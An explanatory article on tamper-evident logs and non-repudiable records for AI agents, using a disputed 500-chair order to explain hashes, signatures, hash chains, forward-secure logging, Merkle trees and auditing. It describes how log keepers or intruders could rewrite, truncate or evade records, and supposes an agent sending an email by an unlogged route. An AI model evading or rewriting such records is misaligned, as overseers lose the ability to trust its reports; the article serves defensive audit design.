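# Tamper-evident logs and non-repudiable records of what AI agents do

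## What a disputed agent action needs from a record

A tamper-evident log is a record in which later alteration leaves traces that a checker can find. A non-repudiable record is evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having sent, received or authorised something. Computer security has used both for decades. Both now matter for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that send messages, operate other software and make payments for people and firms. Agents also pass work on to one another, often with nobody watching. When the result is wrong, the records are most of the evidence available in a dispute.

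Suppose the owner of a small shop authorises her purchasing agent to spend up to £2,000 on 50 chairs at £40 each. The purchasing agent passes the job to another firm's sourcing agent, which orders 500 chairs for £20,000 from a furniture supplier's sales agent. The owner denies ordering them, the supplier wants payment, and the shop, the sourcing firm and the supplier each hold their own log.

The extra zero could have been introduced at several points. The purchasing agent may have asked for 500. The sourcing agent may have misread 50, or the supplier's software may have garbled a correct order. An intruder may have used somebody's credentials. The owner may also have approved 500 chairs and since changed their mind.

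### Agents, harnesses and principals

A language model on its own only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, runs the tool calls it requests and returns the results. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness also writes the record of the run. So when the sourcing firm presents "the agent's log", it is presenting a file that its own harness wrote.

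An agent's principal is the person, firm or other agent on whose behalf it acts. The shop owner is the principal of the purchasing agent, which is the principal of the sourcing agent for this one job. The sourcing agent therefore works for the shop, but it runs on another firm's machines and under that firm's settings. The delegation chain is the sequence through which the task and the authority passed, from owner to purchasing agent to sourcing agent. The supplier has its own short chain, which ends in the sales agent, and the two chains meet at the order.

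Logs tend to record the last step in a chain of delegation and miss the earlier ones. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses an add-on to call an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not who set the task. They add that when several companies are involved, there may be no single party that holds the whole trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping trails coherent across organisations. That works inside one company's system, but the chair order has no such operator because it involves three firms that happened to deal with one another.

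### Splitting the dispute into questions

"What happened with the chairs?" is too coarse a question to put to a log. It contains at least seven others.

| Question | In the chair order |
|---|---|
| Did anyone send this message? | Did an order for 500 chairs reach the sales agent, or does the figure exist only in the supplier's log? |
| Who sent it? | Was it the sourcing agent, or an intruder with its credentials? |
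| When? | Had the owner already withdrawn her instruction? |
| Is the record complete? | Did the sourcing agent receive a correction that its log lacks? |
| Is the record true? | The purchasing agent's log has an entry for 50 chairs. Did the agent in fact ask for 50? |
| Who authorised the act? | The owner's permission stopped at £2,000. Did anyone with the power to do so approve £20,000? |
| Who was at fault? | If the sourcing agent misread the number, should the loss fall on the firm that runs it, on the owner who relied on it, or on a supplier that never queried the order? |

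Answering one of these questions may not settle the others. Suppose the supplier proves that the sourcing agent sent the order. The owner can accept that proof and still refuse to pay, because it doesn't show that she gave the agent permission to send it.

Nian and colleagues list five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They call a system auditable when it preserves enough trustworthy evidence to answer these questions. Auditability makes possible their goal of accountability, which they define as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Their first question covers whether something was sent, who sent it, and when. Combining these is reasonable for an auditor inside one firm, but opponents in a dispute will each challenge a different part, so it helps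 to keep the parts separate.

What a log can show depends first on which fields it has. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises compliance guidance under which a log should record the agent's identity, the human authoriser, the data accessed, the operation, the result of any policy check and a timestamp. Under the same guidance, the system should write these fields at the moment of the event instead of reconstructing them afterwards. If the sourcing firm's log holds only "place order: success", cryptography cannot recover the quantity ordered from it.

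Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, presents a teaching case in which the answers differ. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its written policy specifies what this means for emails with attachments. Each one needs a permission, approved beforehand, that names the recipient and the file. Three separate systems keep records: the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

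For one email, the agent's log, the gateway and the permission server all show the same recipient and attachment, and the server shows that a user approved both before sending, so the email met the policy. For a second email, the agent's log and the gateway both show that it was sent, and the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the permission server has no approval that covers it. If the server's log is complete, this email broke the policy, because a click in the agent's own interface does not grant authority. Zhao says it is undecidable whether a third email met the policy, because the agent's log names no permission and the server's log for that hour was lost. The missing log is not evidence of a violation. Even when the records show whether an email met the policy, they don't establish what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

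### Why ordinary logs carry little weight between opponents

Most agent logs exist to help engineers debug failed runs. The engineers trust their own machines and have no motive to deceive themselves. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which products such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect traces from inside the agent's process or from the infrastructure around it. These traces are unreliable in a dispute for two reasons. If an attacker has taken over the agent, or it has a bug, the code that misbehaved also wrote the trace. And the agent's operator can rewrite the trace before anyone else sees it.

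The sourcing firm in the chair case has a £20,000 incentive for its log to show an instruction for 500. If the log is an ordinary database table, the firm can change "50" to "500" with one command and leave no trace. The firm may well be honest, but its log would look the same either way, so the owner has no reason to accept it. The same problem applies to the supplier's log and the owner's own.

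Ordinary logs still have some value as evidence. An entry that damages the party who kept it is somewhat credible. If the sourcing firm's own log has an instruction for 50 followed by an order for 500, the firm will struggle to explain it away. Matching entries in logs that opponents kept separately are also hard to fake. But the parties can't count on having either kind of evidence.

Figuera proposes a stricter standard for a record of an agent's action. Neither the agent nor its operator should be able to forge it. The owner should be able to verify it without help and retrieve it later, even if the agent is gone, and the operators of any public system that stores it should not be able to read it. It should come from a party that was present at the event and is structurally separate from the agent. In his design, that party is the service that receives the agent's request. This is a real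 improvement for an owner who distrusts whoever runs her agent. In the chair order, however, the receiving service is the supplier, which is separate from the sourcing agent but has an interest in being paid.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Better records use three cryptographic tools, which differ mainly in whom they can convince.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. A toy version might write "50 chairs at £40" as the number 5040, divide it by 97 and keep the remainder, 93. If someone later changed the order to 500 chairs, the number would become 50040 and the remainder 85, so anyone who had noted down 93 would spot the change. But 51 chairs at £37 (5137) also gives 93, so the toy version would miss that change. A real function such as SHA-256 has so many possible outputs, and mixes its input so thoroughly,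 that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

A hash alone can't reliably reveal deliberate tampering, because whoever alters the order can also replace the old hash with a new one. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards*, from the US standards institute NIST, therefore advises against relying on a hash alone unless the risk of deliberate alteration is very low. The hash helps only if the checker has the original value from a source the forger cannot change.

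A message authentication code (MAC) fixes that weakness with a secret key. Suppose the shop and the sourcing firm share the key 12 and put it in front of the number before dividing, so that 125040 leaves a remainder of 7. The purchasing agent sends the order with the code 7, and the sourcing firm repeats the calculation. A match shows that the order came from somebody who knows the key and did not change on the way. Real codes use long random keys and far stronger arithmetic. This is enough between the two of them, because the sourcing firm knows it did not write the message itself.

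The code is useless for persuading anyone else because the sourcing firm also knows the key. The firm can just as easily work out the code for 500 chairs, which is 1, and present that to a judge as the shop's order. The same weakness appears in any larger group. NIST notes that if three parties share a key, a recipient can tell that one of the other two produced the code but has no proof of which one.

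A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The signer holds two related keys, a private one that makes signatures and a public one that checks them. In a miniature version of RSA, a widely used scheme, suppose the shop's public key is the pair 143 and 7, and its private key is 103. To sign the order for 50 chairs, the purchasing agent raises the hash, 93, to the power 103, divides by 143 and keeps the remainder, 37, as the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key by raising 37 to the power 7 and dividing by 143, which leaves a remainder of 93, the same as the hash. If someone attaches the same signature to an order for 500 chairs, the check fails because the hash of that order is 85. Forging a new signature requires the private key, and the way to compute that from the public key is to factor 143 into 11 and 13. Real keys use a number hundreds of digits long in place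 of 143, and factoring it is supposed to be infeasible.

The sourcing firm can check the shop's signature but can't create one, and it can give the signature to a judge who can check it too. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) calls this property non-repudiation: the recipient can use the signature as evidence to a third party, and the signer cannot easily disown it later. The word has a different meaning in law. The technical property holds only if the signer kept the private key secret, because a signature shows which key was used but doesn't show who used it.

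It also matters who signed which record. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for dealings between organisations in which each organisation signs the entries in its own log. The paper claims that an agent's logged action cannot later be denied, provided nobody stole the organisation's key. But a supplier that signs a log entry for 500 chairs commits only itself to that account. To commit the sourcing firm, the supplier needs the order signed by the sourcing agent, and the design does have the requesting agent sign its request.

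A signature alone does not prove when someone made it, because the signer can type any date into the message. NIST's guideline gives the example of two wills, where the valid one is whichever the deceased signed last before death. A cancelled chair order raises the same problem.

Dates have recently become more important for another reason. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the broken algorithms, but they see no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Mozilla understands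 there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who tells people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

Many designs for agent records, including Figuera's, sign with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme. If such signatures become forgeable in a few years, the sourcing firm could dismiss a genuine 2026 order as a later forgery, unless independent evidence shows the signature already existed in 2026. Records that may be needed as evidence for years should therefore move to the post-quantum algorithms now. Hashes are probably safer. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) argued in July that language models will not break shared-key cryptography, but he wrote before the December announcement and discussed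 the cipher AES, not hash functions.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-proof and true

These tools can reveal changes to a file but can't prevent them, so the sourcing firm can still overwrite or delete its log. NIST's guideline states that integrity cannot be guaranteed, and that a check can only detect changes with high probability. The term "tamper-proof" therefore overstates what the tools can do. Zhao advises buyers who see it in a sales document to ask which record the agent does not write, and holds that no evidence can establish that a log is literally tamper-proof.

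Integrity means only that data did not change between two moments, such as writing and reading. Nian and colleagues grade it in four steps: no protection, logs that only accept additions, logs whose entries are linked by hashes, and signed records. Even a signed record can be false. If the purchasing agent asked for 500 chairs but its harness recorded 50, hashing and signing the entry will preserve the wrong number.

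Missing entries are harder still. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a definition in which a tamper-evident trail reveals gaps as well as changes and deletions, but this can only hold for entries that somebody wrote. In Zhao's email case, the agent's log has linked hashes and valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have been using the same account. The agent's log passes its check in all three cases.

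## Hash chains and logs that survive a stolen key

The entries in such a log form a hash chain, because each contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose the sourcing firm's log of the chair order has three entries: the purchasing agent's instruction for 50 chairs at £40, the sourcing agent's order for 500, and the supplier's invoice for £20,000. The toy hash function that divides by 97 is enough to chain them. For each entry, we write the previous hash in front of the entry's own number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder as the new hash.

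| Entry | Number to hash | Hash | Number after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 5040 | 93 | 50040 | 85 |
| Order | 93 50040 | 16 | 85 50040 | 72 |
| Invoice | 16 20000 | 3 | 72 20000 | 96 |

The two right-hand columns show what happens if the firm changes the instruction from 50 chairs to 500. The stored hash, 93, no longer matches the entry. If the firm replaces 93 with 85, the second hash fails because the firm calculated it from 93, and repairing the second hash makes the third fail.

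But the firm holds the whole log, so it can repair all three. Even with a million entries, this takes a computer seconds. The result is a consistent chain that ends in 96, and only someone who knows it used to end in 3 can tell that it changed. A chain by itself proves very little against the party that keeps it, but an outsider who saves the short number at the end of the chain can later check whether the firm has changed anything before that point.

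### Putting the latest hash out of reach

The latest hash has to go somewhere the firm can't change it. The firm could send it to the shop owner every evening or publish it in a newspaper. Stornetta (1992) states the general principle that, to show a document existed before a given moment, someone must cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe.

Commercial time-stamping does this with a trusted third party. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The firm sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time from a reliable clock and signs the two together. The authority never sees the log. If the firm gets a stamp on the hash 3 on the evening of the order, it can't later use that stamp for a chain that ends in 96.

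This works only if the authority is honest. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) had already described a service that would find it hard to cheat. Each certificate contains a serial number, the time, the client's number, the client's hash and a link made from earlier certificates. When the next request arrives, the service also tells the client who sent it. Suppose the sourcing firm's certificate is number 812 and a florist's is 813. A suspicious shop owner can ask the florist for certificate 813 and check that it includes the sourcing firm's hash. The service couldn't later put a different hash in position 812 without changing a certificate that the florist already holds. It can't post-date a stamp either, because a future certificate must include requests that nobody has made yet. The only remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain of certificates longer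 than any challenger would follow.

Haber and Stornetta also describe a version with no central service. A pseudorandom generator seeded with the hash selects the other clients who must sign the timestamp. If half of all clients would cheat and the scheme requires 100 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10^30 hashes to find one that selects only cheats.

A time-stamp shows that a document is at least as old as the stamp. It doesn't show that the document is true, and the sourcing firm could have written "500" in its log before having it stamped. Stamping works best when nobody yet knows which entries will matter. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company add the hash of every document to a daily log and have that log stamped each evening. The sourcing firm had no reason to alter the "50" until the owner complained, and by then an altered log would no longer match its stamp. But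 a firm that expects trouble can have two versions of its log stamped and later produce whichever one suits it. RFC 3161 stamps don't name the requester, so nothing in them would reveal the second version.

Timestamps can also provide independent evidence that an old signature was made before its algorithm weakened. Haber and Stornetta point out that a new system can stamp an old system's certificates, provided it does so before anyone breaks the old system. A supplier with an Ed25519-signed order could therefore have it stamped now by an authority that signs with a post-quantum algorithm. Haber and Stornetta's linked certificates need this less, because their order in time depends on hashes rather than signatures.

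### Changing the key after every entry

Publishing a hash every evening leaves the day's entries exposed until then. Suppose an intruder breaks into the sourcing firm's server at three in the afternoon and wants to hide the break-in. Even if the server protects its log with a message authentication code, the intruder will find the secret key there and can forge all of that day's entries.

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a remedy, and a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), followed. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with a shared secret key, A_0. For each entry j, with data D_j and a type label W_j, the logging machine does the following:

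1. It derives an encryption key from A_j and W_j, and encrypts the data to give E(D_j).
2. It extends the hash chain: `Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, E(D_j), W_j)`.
3. It computes a code over the new end of the chain: `Z_j = MAC_{A_j}(Y_j)`.
4. It stores the label, the encrypted data, Y_j and Z_j.
5. It hashes the key to get the next one, `A_{j+1} = H(A_j)`, and permanently erases A_j and the encryption key.

The scheme's security depends mostly on the last step. Anyone with A_0 can calculate every later key by hashing, but hashing can't be reversed, so nobody can recover an earlier key from a later one. The trusted machine kept A_0, so it can check the whole log.

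An intruder who takes over just after entry t finds the key A_{t+1}. They can't read entry t or anything before it, and they can't compute a valid code for an altered version. (If they arrive before the machine has replaced the key, entry t is exposed too.) They can delete old entries but not replace them. They can also continue the log from entry t+1 with whatever they like, because they hold all the keys from there on.

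A log has forward security, also called forward integrity, if an attacker who steals the current key can't insert, alter, delete or reorder entries from before the theft without detection. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit the cryptographers Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for logs.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover, because the machine will then record whatever the attacker wants. They add that an attacker might break in without leaving an entry, then log a fake attack hours later. An intact log therefore can't prove that the machine was uncompromised at a given time. If the sourcing firm blames an intruder for the extra zero, its log may not be enough to confirm or refute the claim.

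Another limit is that the scheme can reveal a deletion only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted one. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a printer. Schneier and Kelsey also say that their scheme is of interest only where the machine lacks a constant, reliable link to the trusted machine, since with such a link it can send each entry there as it writes it. Many AI agents run in data centres that are always online, so sending entries immediately is often the simpler and better solution for them. Forward security then protects the entries that have not yet been sent.

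Forward security defends against thieves, but in a dispute between firms it does little against a dishonest owner, because it assumes that the machine erases its keys. The sourcing firm runs its own server, so it can save a copy of A_0 on the first day and later rewrite everything with valid codes. An innocent backup creates a similar risk. A snapshot of a virtual machine's memory at noon preserves the noon key, and anyone who obtains it can forge every entry since. Schneier and Kelsey's cross-linking helps more. Each machine regularly records in its own log the latest chain hashes of the machines it deals with. If the supplier's log contains the sourcing firm's hash from the day of the order, the sourcing firm can't rewrite its earlier entries unless the supplier cooperates.

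### Cutting off the end

Suppose the log has ten entries, the last two record the break-in, and the intruder deletes both. The remaining eight still form a valid chain with valid codes, so the log looks as if nothing has happened since the eighth. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and argue that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, Bellare and Yee's, and a later public-key version by Holt all fail to detect it. The trusted machine won't detect the deletion unless it has the expected number of entries.

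Schneier and Kelsey's scheme can't reveal truncation while a log is still open, but it can once the log should have been closed. The machine ends each log with a closing record and then erases the last key. An intruder who holds the key for entry 11 can't forge a closing record in position 9, so a truncated log will lack one. This suits an agent that opens a log for one task and closes it when the task ends. It helps less with a server that keeps a log open for months. It also helps less with a machine that crashes, because a crash leaves the log without a closing record even if nobody has tampered with it.

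Regular contact with the trusted machine limits which entries an intruder can delete undetected. If the trusted machine learned at two o'clock that the log had eight entries, the intruder can't cut it to seven, though entries added since then remain at risk. Hoang, Wu and Yuan mention in *Faster Yet Safer* that the auditor can also ask the logging machine to sign a known message just before an audit. If the intruder had deleted entries 9 and 10, they would need the erased key for entry 9 to add that message correctly.

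Ma and Tsudik also found a weakness in how a verifier might check the log. Suppose the entries are not encrypted, and the intruder changes the instruction for 50 chairs to 500 and recomputes the chain as in the table above. The old codes no longer match, but the intruder can add a fourth entry with a valid code because they hold its key. A verifier who asks the trusted machine to check only the last code will accept the altered log. Checking every code exposes the change, so anyone who relies on such a log should insist on a full check.

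Their solution replaces the separate codes with one tag for the whole log. After each entry, the machine computes that entry's code and hashes it together with the old tag: `tag_i = H(tag_{i-1}, MAC_{A_i}(L_i))`, where L_i is the entry. It then erases the old tag, the code and the key. To cut the log back to eight entries, the intruder needs tag 8, but the machine has erased it and the intruder can't recover it from tag 10.

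Ma and Tsudik also built versions with digital signatures, known as forward-secure aggregate signatures. These suit disputes between firms better because anyone can check them, but they were slow. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, signing an entry and updating the key took between 5.55 and 30 milliseconds. Hoang and colleagues' QuickLog2, which uses a secret-key tag, signs a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds, at least 27,000 times faster. The computers were different, but most of that gap comes from using secret-key tags instead of signatures.

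### Logging at the level of the operating system

Speed matters because some logs grow very quickly. For example, the operating system can record every system call, which is a program's request to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. This log is useful because the harness doesn't write it. It can show that the sourcing agent's process contacted the supplier at 14:05, but usually not how many chairs the agent ordered.

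The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, normally puts each new log entry in a queue, and a separate program signs and stores it later. Hoang and colleagues explain that this delay grows with the system's load. An attacker can trigger a burst of activity, gain full control of the machine during the delay, and edit the evidence before the program signs it. Forward security can't protect these entries because they had no authentication code when the attacker took control.

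*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that signs each entry inside the kernel immediately after the event and then replaces the key. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so cores don't have to wait for one another. Nitro also saves a copy of the tag from time to time, which lets an auditor work out how much of a damaged log is still sound. If these copies were unencrypted, an intruder could truncate the log to an earlier point and restore the tag saved there. Nitro therefore encrypts each copy with a value that it then discards, and which the auditor can recalculate from the starting secret. In repeated trials with two known attacks, Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unaltered entries.

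In stress tests, Zhao and colleagues report improvements of 10 to 25 times in the extra processor time that logging costs, and of 2 to 10 times with everyday applications. Nitro's overhead was similar to or lower than that of eAudit, a fast logger with no tamper evidence. The more striking results concern the log data that each system simply lost under heavy load:

| System | Reveals tampering? | Log data lost in seven stress tests |
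|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's codes added | Yes | 10–52% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

QuickLog2 lost 31% while the machine compiled the Linux kernel and at least 90% in each of the other six tests. These workloads were deliberately extreme. A coding agent that compiles large programs might come near them, but an agent that orders furniture would not. NoDrop, which relies on special features of Intel processors, is designed to lose nothing, but its overhead was on average more than ten times Nitro's.

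A protected log that has lost 90% of its data may be less useful for reconstructing events than an unprotected log that has lost 2%. Cryptography also doesn't reliably reveal the loss. If a logger drops an entry after signing it, the check fails just as it would if an intruder had deleted the entry, and an honest firm looks guilty. If the logger drops the entry before signing it, the rest of the log passes. Suppose the purchasing agent noticed the 500 and sent a correction, but the sourcing firm's overloaded server dropped the entry recording its arrival before signing it. The firm could then produce an intact log and sincerely say that no correction came.

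## Merkle trees and short proofs about long logs

A hash chain is slow to check. Suppose an auditor holds the latest hash of the sourcing firm's log, which has grown by a million entries since the chair order. To prove that the log still contains the instruction for 50 chairs, the firm must hand over everything from that entry to the end, because the auditor needs each hash to calculate the next. Maniatis and Baker, in *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, complained that most earlier work had ignored this problem, which becomes serious when the entry is years old and billions of others have followed it.

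A Merkle tree avoids most of the work of checking an entry in a hash chain. The logging software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash is left. This root hash depends on every entry, as the last hash of a chain does, but it is only a few hashing steps from any single entry.

### Building the tree

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define the tree for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. For a single entry d, and for a longer list D, the Merkle tree hash (MTH) is:

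`MTH({d}) = HASH(0x00 || d)`

`MTH(D) = HASH(0x01 || MTH(left part) || MTH(right part))`

The sign || means "followed by", and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. The size of the left part is the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries. Seven entries therefore split into four and three, and the three split into two and one.

The toy hash function that divides by 97 can build such a tree. The toy version puts 1 in front of entries and 2 in front of pairs of hashes, because a leading zero wouldn't change a number. It also writes every hash with two digits. The sourcing firm's log starts with the three entries about the chairs and continues with four about other customers' orders.

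| Entry | Number to hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction: 50 chairs at £40 | 1 5040 | 05 |
| 2. Order: 500 chairs at £40 | 1 50040 | 78 |
| 3. Invoice: £20,000 | 1 20000 | 11 |
| 4. Order: 12 desks at £90 | 1 1290 | 38 |
| 5. Order: 8 lamps at £30 | 1 830 | 84 |
| 6. Order: 20 stools at £25 | 1 2025 | 94 |
| 7. Order: 4 shelves at £65 | 1 465 | 10 |

The first two hashes, 05 and 78, combine into the number 20578, which leaves a remainder of 14. The other pairs work the same way:

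```
                        33
                  /           \
            52                     53
          /    \                 /    \
      14          89          73       |
     /  \        /  \        /  \      |
   05    78    11    38    84    94    10
    1     2     3     4     5     6     7
```

The prefixes stop anyone from passing off part of the tree as an entry. Without them, the software would combine 14 and 89 by hashing 1489, which is also how the log would record an order for 14 chairs at £89. The firm could then appear to prove that the log contains such an order, although nobody placed it. With the prefixes, the software hashes 21489 for the pair and would hash 11489 for the order.

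Bitcoin's tree of transactions lacks these prefixes. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* (2019) explains how an attacker could use a 64-byte transaction, exactly as long as two hashes, to make a lightweight wallet accept a payment that never took place. The attack would take roughly 2^81 attempts, which is a lot of computation but far less than the 2^128 attempts one would expect. *BIP 54* (Poinsot and Corallo, 2024) proposes banning transactions of that length.

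Entry 7 has no partner, so its hash moves up unchanged until it is paired with 73. Bitcoin instead pairs a lone hash with itself. As a result, a list of six transactions has the same root as a longer list that repeats the last two, and in an agent's log the same flaw could make one order look like two. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a recorder for AI agents that also duplicates the last hash, but its records carry sequence numbers, so a repeated record would be easy to spot.

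### Proving that an entry is in the log

Once the log has seven entries, the sourcing firm signs the root hash, 33, together with the number of entries. The result is a signed tree head, which fixes the whole log at that moment. Suppose the owner has this tree head and wants proof that the log contains her agent's instruction. The firm sends her the entry, its position and three hashes: 78, 89 and 53. These hashes are an inclusion proof (older papers say membership proof), and she checks it as follows:

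1. She hashes the entry itself: 15040 leaves 5.
2. She combines 05 with the 78 she received: 20578 leaves 14.
3. She combines 14 with 89: 21489 leaves 52.
4. She combines 52 with 53: 25253 leaves 33, which matches the signed root.

If the firm sends an instruction for 500 chairs with the same three hashes, she gets 78, 39, 30 and finally 64 instead of 33, so she rejects it. With the toy function, the firm could soon find other hashes that lead from the false entry to 33, but a real hash function prevents this.

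### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof applies to only one tree head. Suppose the owner also saved an earlier tree head, from when the log had three entries. Its root was 71, the result of combining 14 and 11. She wants to know whether those three entries are unchanged in the seven-entry log.

The firm sends a consistency proof (called an incremental proof in older papers) of four hashes: 11, 38, 14 and 53. She combines 14 and 11 and gets 71, the old root, so these two hashes represent the first three entries. She then uses the same two to calculate the new root: 11 and 38 give 89, 14 and 89 give 52, and 52 and 53 give 33. Both roots depend on the same 14 and 11, so the first three entries must be identical in both versions. She needed the old tree head for this check, but none of the entries. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* therefore advises clients to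 keep their own copies of tree heads.

For a log of n entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log2 n hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. For 80 million entries, log2 n is about 26.3, so an inclusion proof needs at most 27 hashes, or 864 bytes with 32-byte SHA-256 hashes. Doubling the log to 160 million entries would raise that maximum by only one hash.

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proof sizes in PunkGo, a program that logs what AI agents do on a personal computer. A proof contained 4 hashes for a log of 10 entries, and 14 hashes (448 bytes) for a log of 10,000. PunkGo recorded about 400 actions per second, which is plenty for one person's agents. But producing a proof from 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds, and this time grew in proportion to the log because the program first loads every stored hash. This is a flaw in the program, which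 could be changed to load only the hashes it needs.

The proofs contain no signatures, so if a signature scheme weakens, the logger can sign the current root with a newer algorithm, and that one signature covers every earlier entry.

### A log whose keeper nobody trusts

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced the history tree, which is essentially the same structure as the tree in RFC 9162. In their system, clients send events to an untrusted logger, and auditors check it. In the chair order, the purchasing agent could be a client, the sourcing firm the logger, and an accounting firm the auditor. The system needs at least one honest auditor, and clients have to behave correctly only while they are adding an event.

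Forward security depends on the logger being honest until an intruder takes over, and on the clients being honest throughout. Crosby and Wallach instead assume that the logger may be dishonest from the first entry, which is more realistic when the logger is a party to the dispute.

Five algorithms make up the system. C_j is the signed tree head that the logger issues after adding event j.

| Algorithm | Who runs it | What it does |
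|---|---|---|
| ADD(X) | Logger | Appends event X and returns a new signed tree head |
| INCR.GEN(C_i, C_j) | Logger | Produces a consistency proof between two tree heads |
| MEMBERSHIP.GEN(i, C_j) | Logger | Returns event i with an inclusion proof |
| INCR.VF | Client or auditor | Checks a consistency proof |
| MEMBERSHIP.VF | Client or auditor | Checks an inclusion proof |

By their definition, a log is tamper-evident if these algorithms satisfy historical consistency. Suppose a valid consistency proof links a tree head, C_j, to a later one, C_k. If valid inclusion proofs show that event i is X' under C_j and X'' under C_k, where i is no later than j, then X' must equal X''. So once the sourcing firm has proved two tree heads consistent, it can't show 50 chairs under one and 500 under the other for the same event.

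Crosby and Wallach tested the design on four million log messages from their department's servers, repeated 20 times to make 80 million. In a hash chain of that length, the proof for a randomly chosen event would contain 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB at 20 bytes each. The history tree's proofs averaged about 3 KB. This is more than the 540 bytes that 27 hashes would take up, partly because each proof also covered the path to the newest event and every hash came with 20 bytes of labels for searching.

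The logger handled 1,750 events per second on one core of a 2007 desktop computer. Signing tree heads took 83% of the processing time, and without signing the rate rose to 10,500 events per second. The logger produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent events, but only 32 per second for events scattered across the whole log, because the computer had to fetch those from disk.

Maniatis and Baker had earlier tried to speed up hash chains by adding links that skip over many entries. Crosby and Wallach object that a dishonest logger could make these links inconsistent with the rest of the chain, so an auditor who is new to the log must still read all of it. A tree avoids this problem because only one path leads from each entry to the root.

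### Why somebody has to check

Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if nobody audits it. As with a hash chain, the sourcing firm can change the instruction to 500 chairs, rebuild the seven-entry tree and sign the new root, 64. Anyone who has only this root will accept an inclusion proof for 500 chairs. Others will discover the fraud only if somebody with the old root, 71, demands a consistency proof between the two roots, which the firm can't produce.

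Clients must pass each signed tree head on to auditors as soon as they receive it, because the client, like the logger, may later want to change the log. Suppose the purchasing agent really did ask for 500 chairs, and the owner and the sourcing firm agree to blame the supplier. If nobody else has the old tree heads, the two of them can throw these away and rebuild the log with an instruction for 50. But if an auditor already has a tree head that covers the original order, the rebuilt log will not match it. Auditors must also compare tree heads with one another, in case the logger shows different versions of the log to different people.

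Each tree head needs to be checked by only one honest auditor. Crosby and Wallach also suggest checking a random sample, which will almost certainly expose a logger that tampers regularly. If auditors check one tree head in 100, a logger that replaces its newest entry 500 times has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. But a logger that replaces one entry once, before issuing any further tree heads, has a 99% chance. When a single order is worth £20,000, the parties should check the tree heads for that order themselves.

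Bindschaedler and colleagues edited an entry at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. A hash chain detected nine of the edits but missed the one to the final entry, because there was no later hash to check it against. Adding Merkle trees detected all ten because there was a saved root to compare with. A saved copy of the chain's last hash would have worked just as well. The edits were also crude, since they left the later hashes unchanged. When the researchers instead created a complete second version of the log, neither the chain nor the trees detected it. Comparing it with roots they had already published on a blockchain detected it every time.

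Zhang acknowledges the same limit in PunkGo, whose users also need to send the roots somewhere else.

### Finding what is missing

Merkle trees are much worse at proving that an entry is absent than that it is present. If the sourcing firm claims that the purchasing agent never sent a correction, a short proof can't confirm that the log has none, and the checker generally has to read every entry. Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter (2015), in *Verifiable Data Structures*, call proofs of absence impractical for this kind of log.

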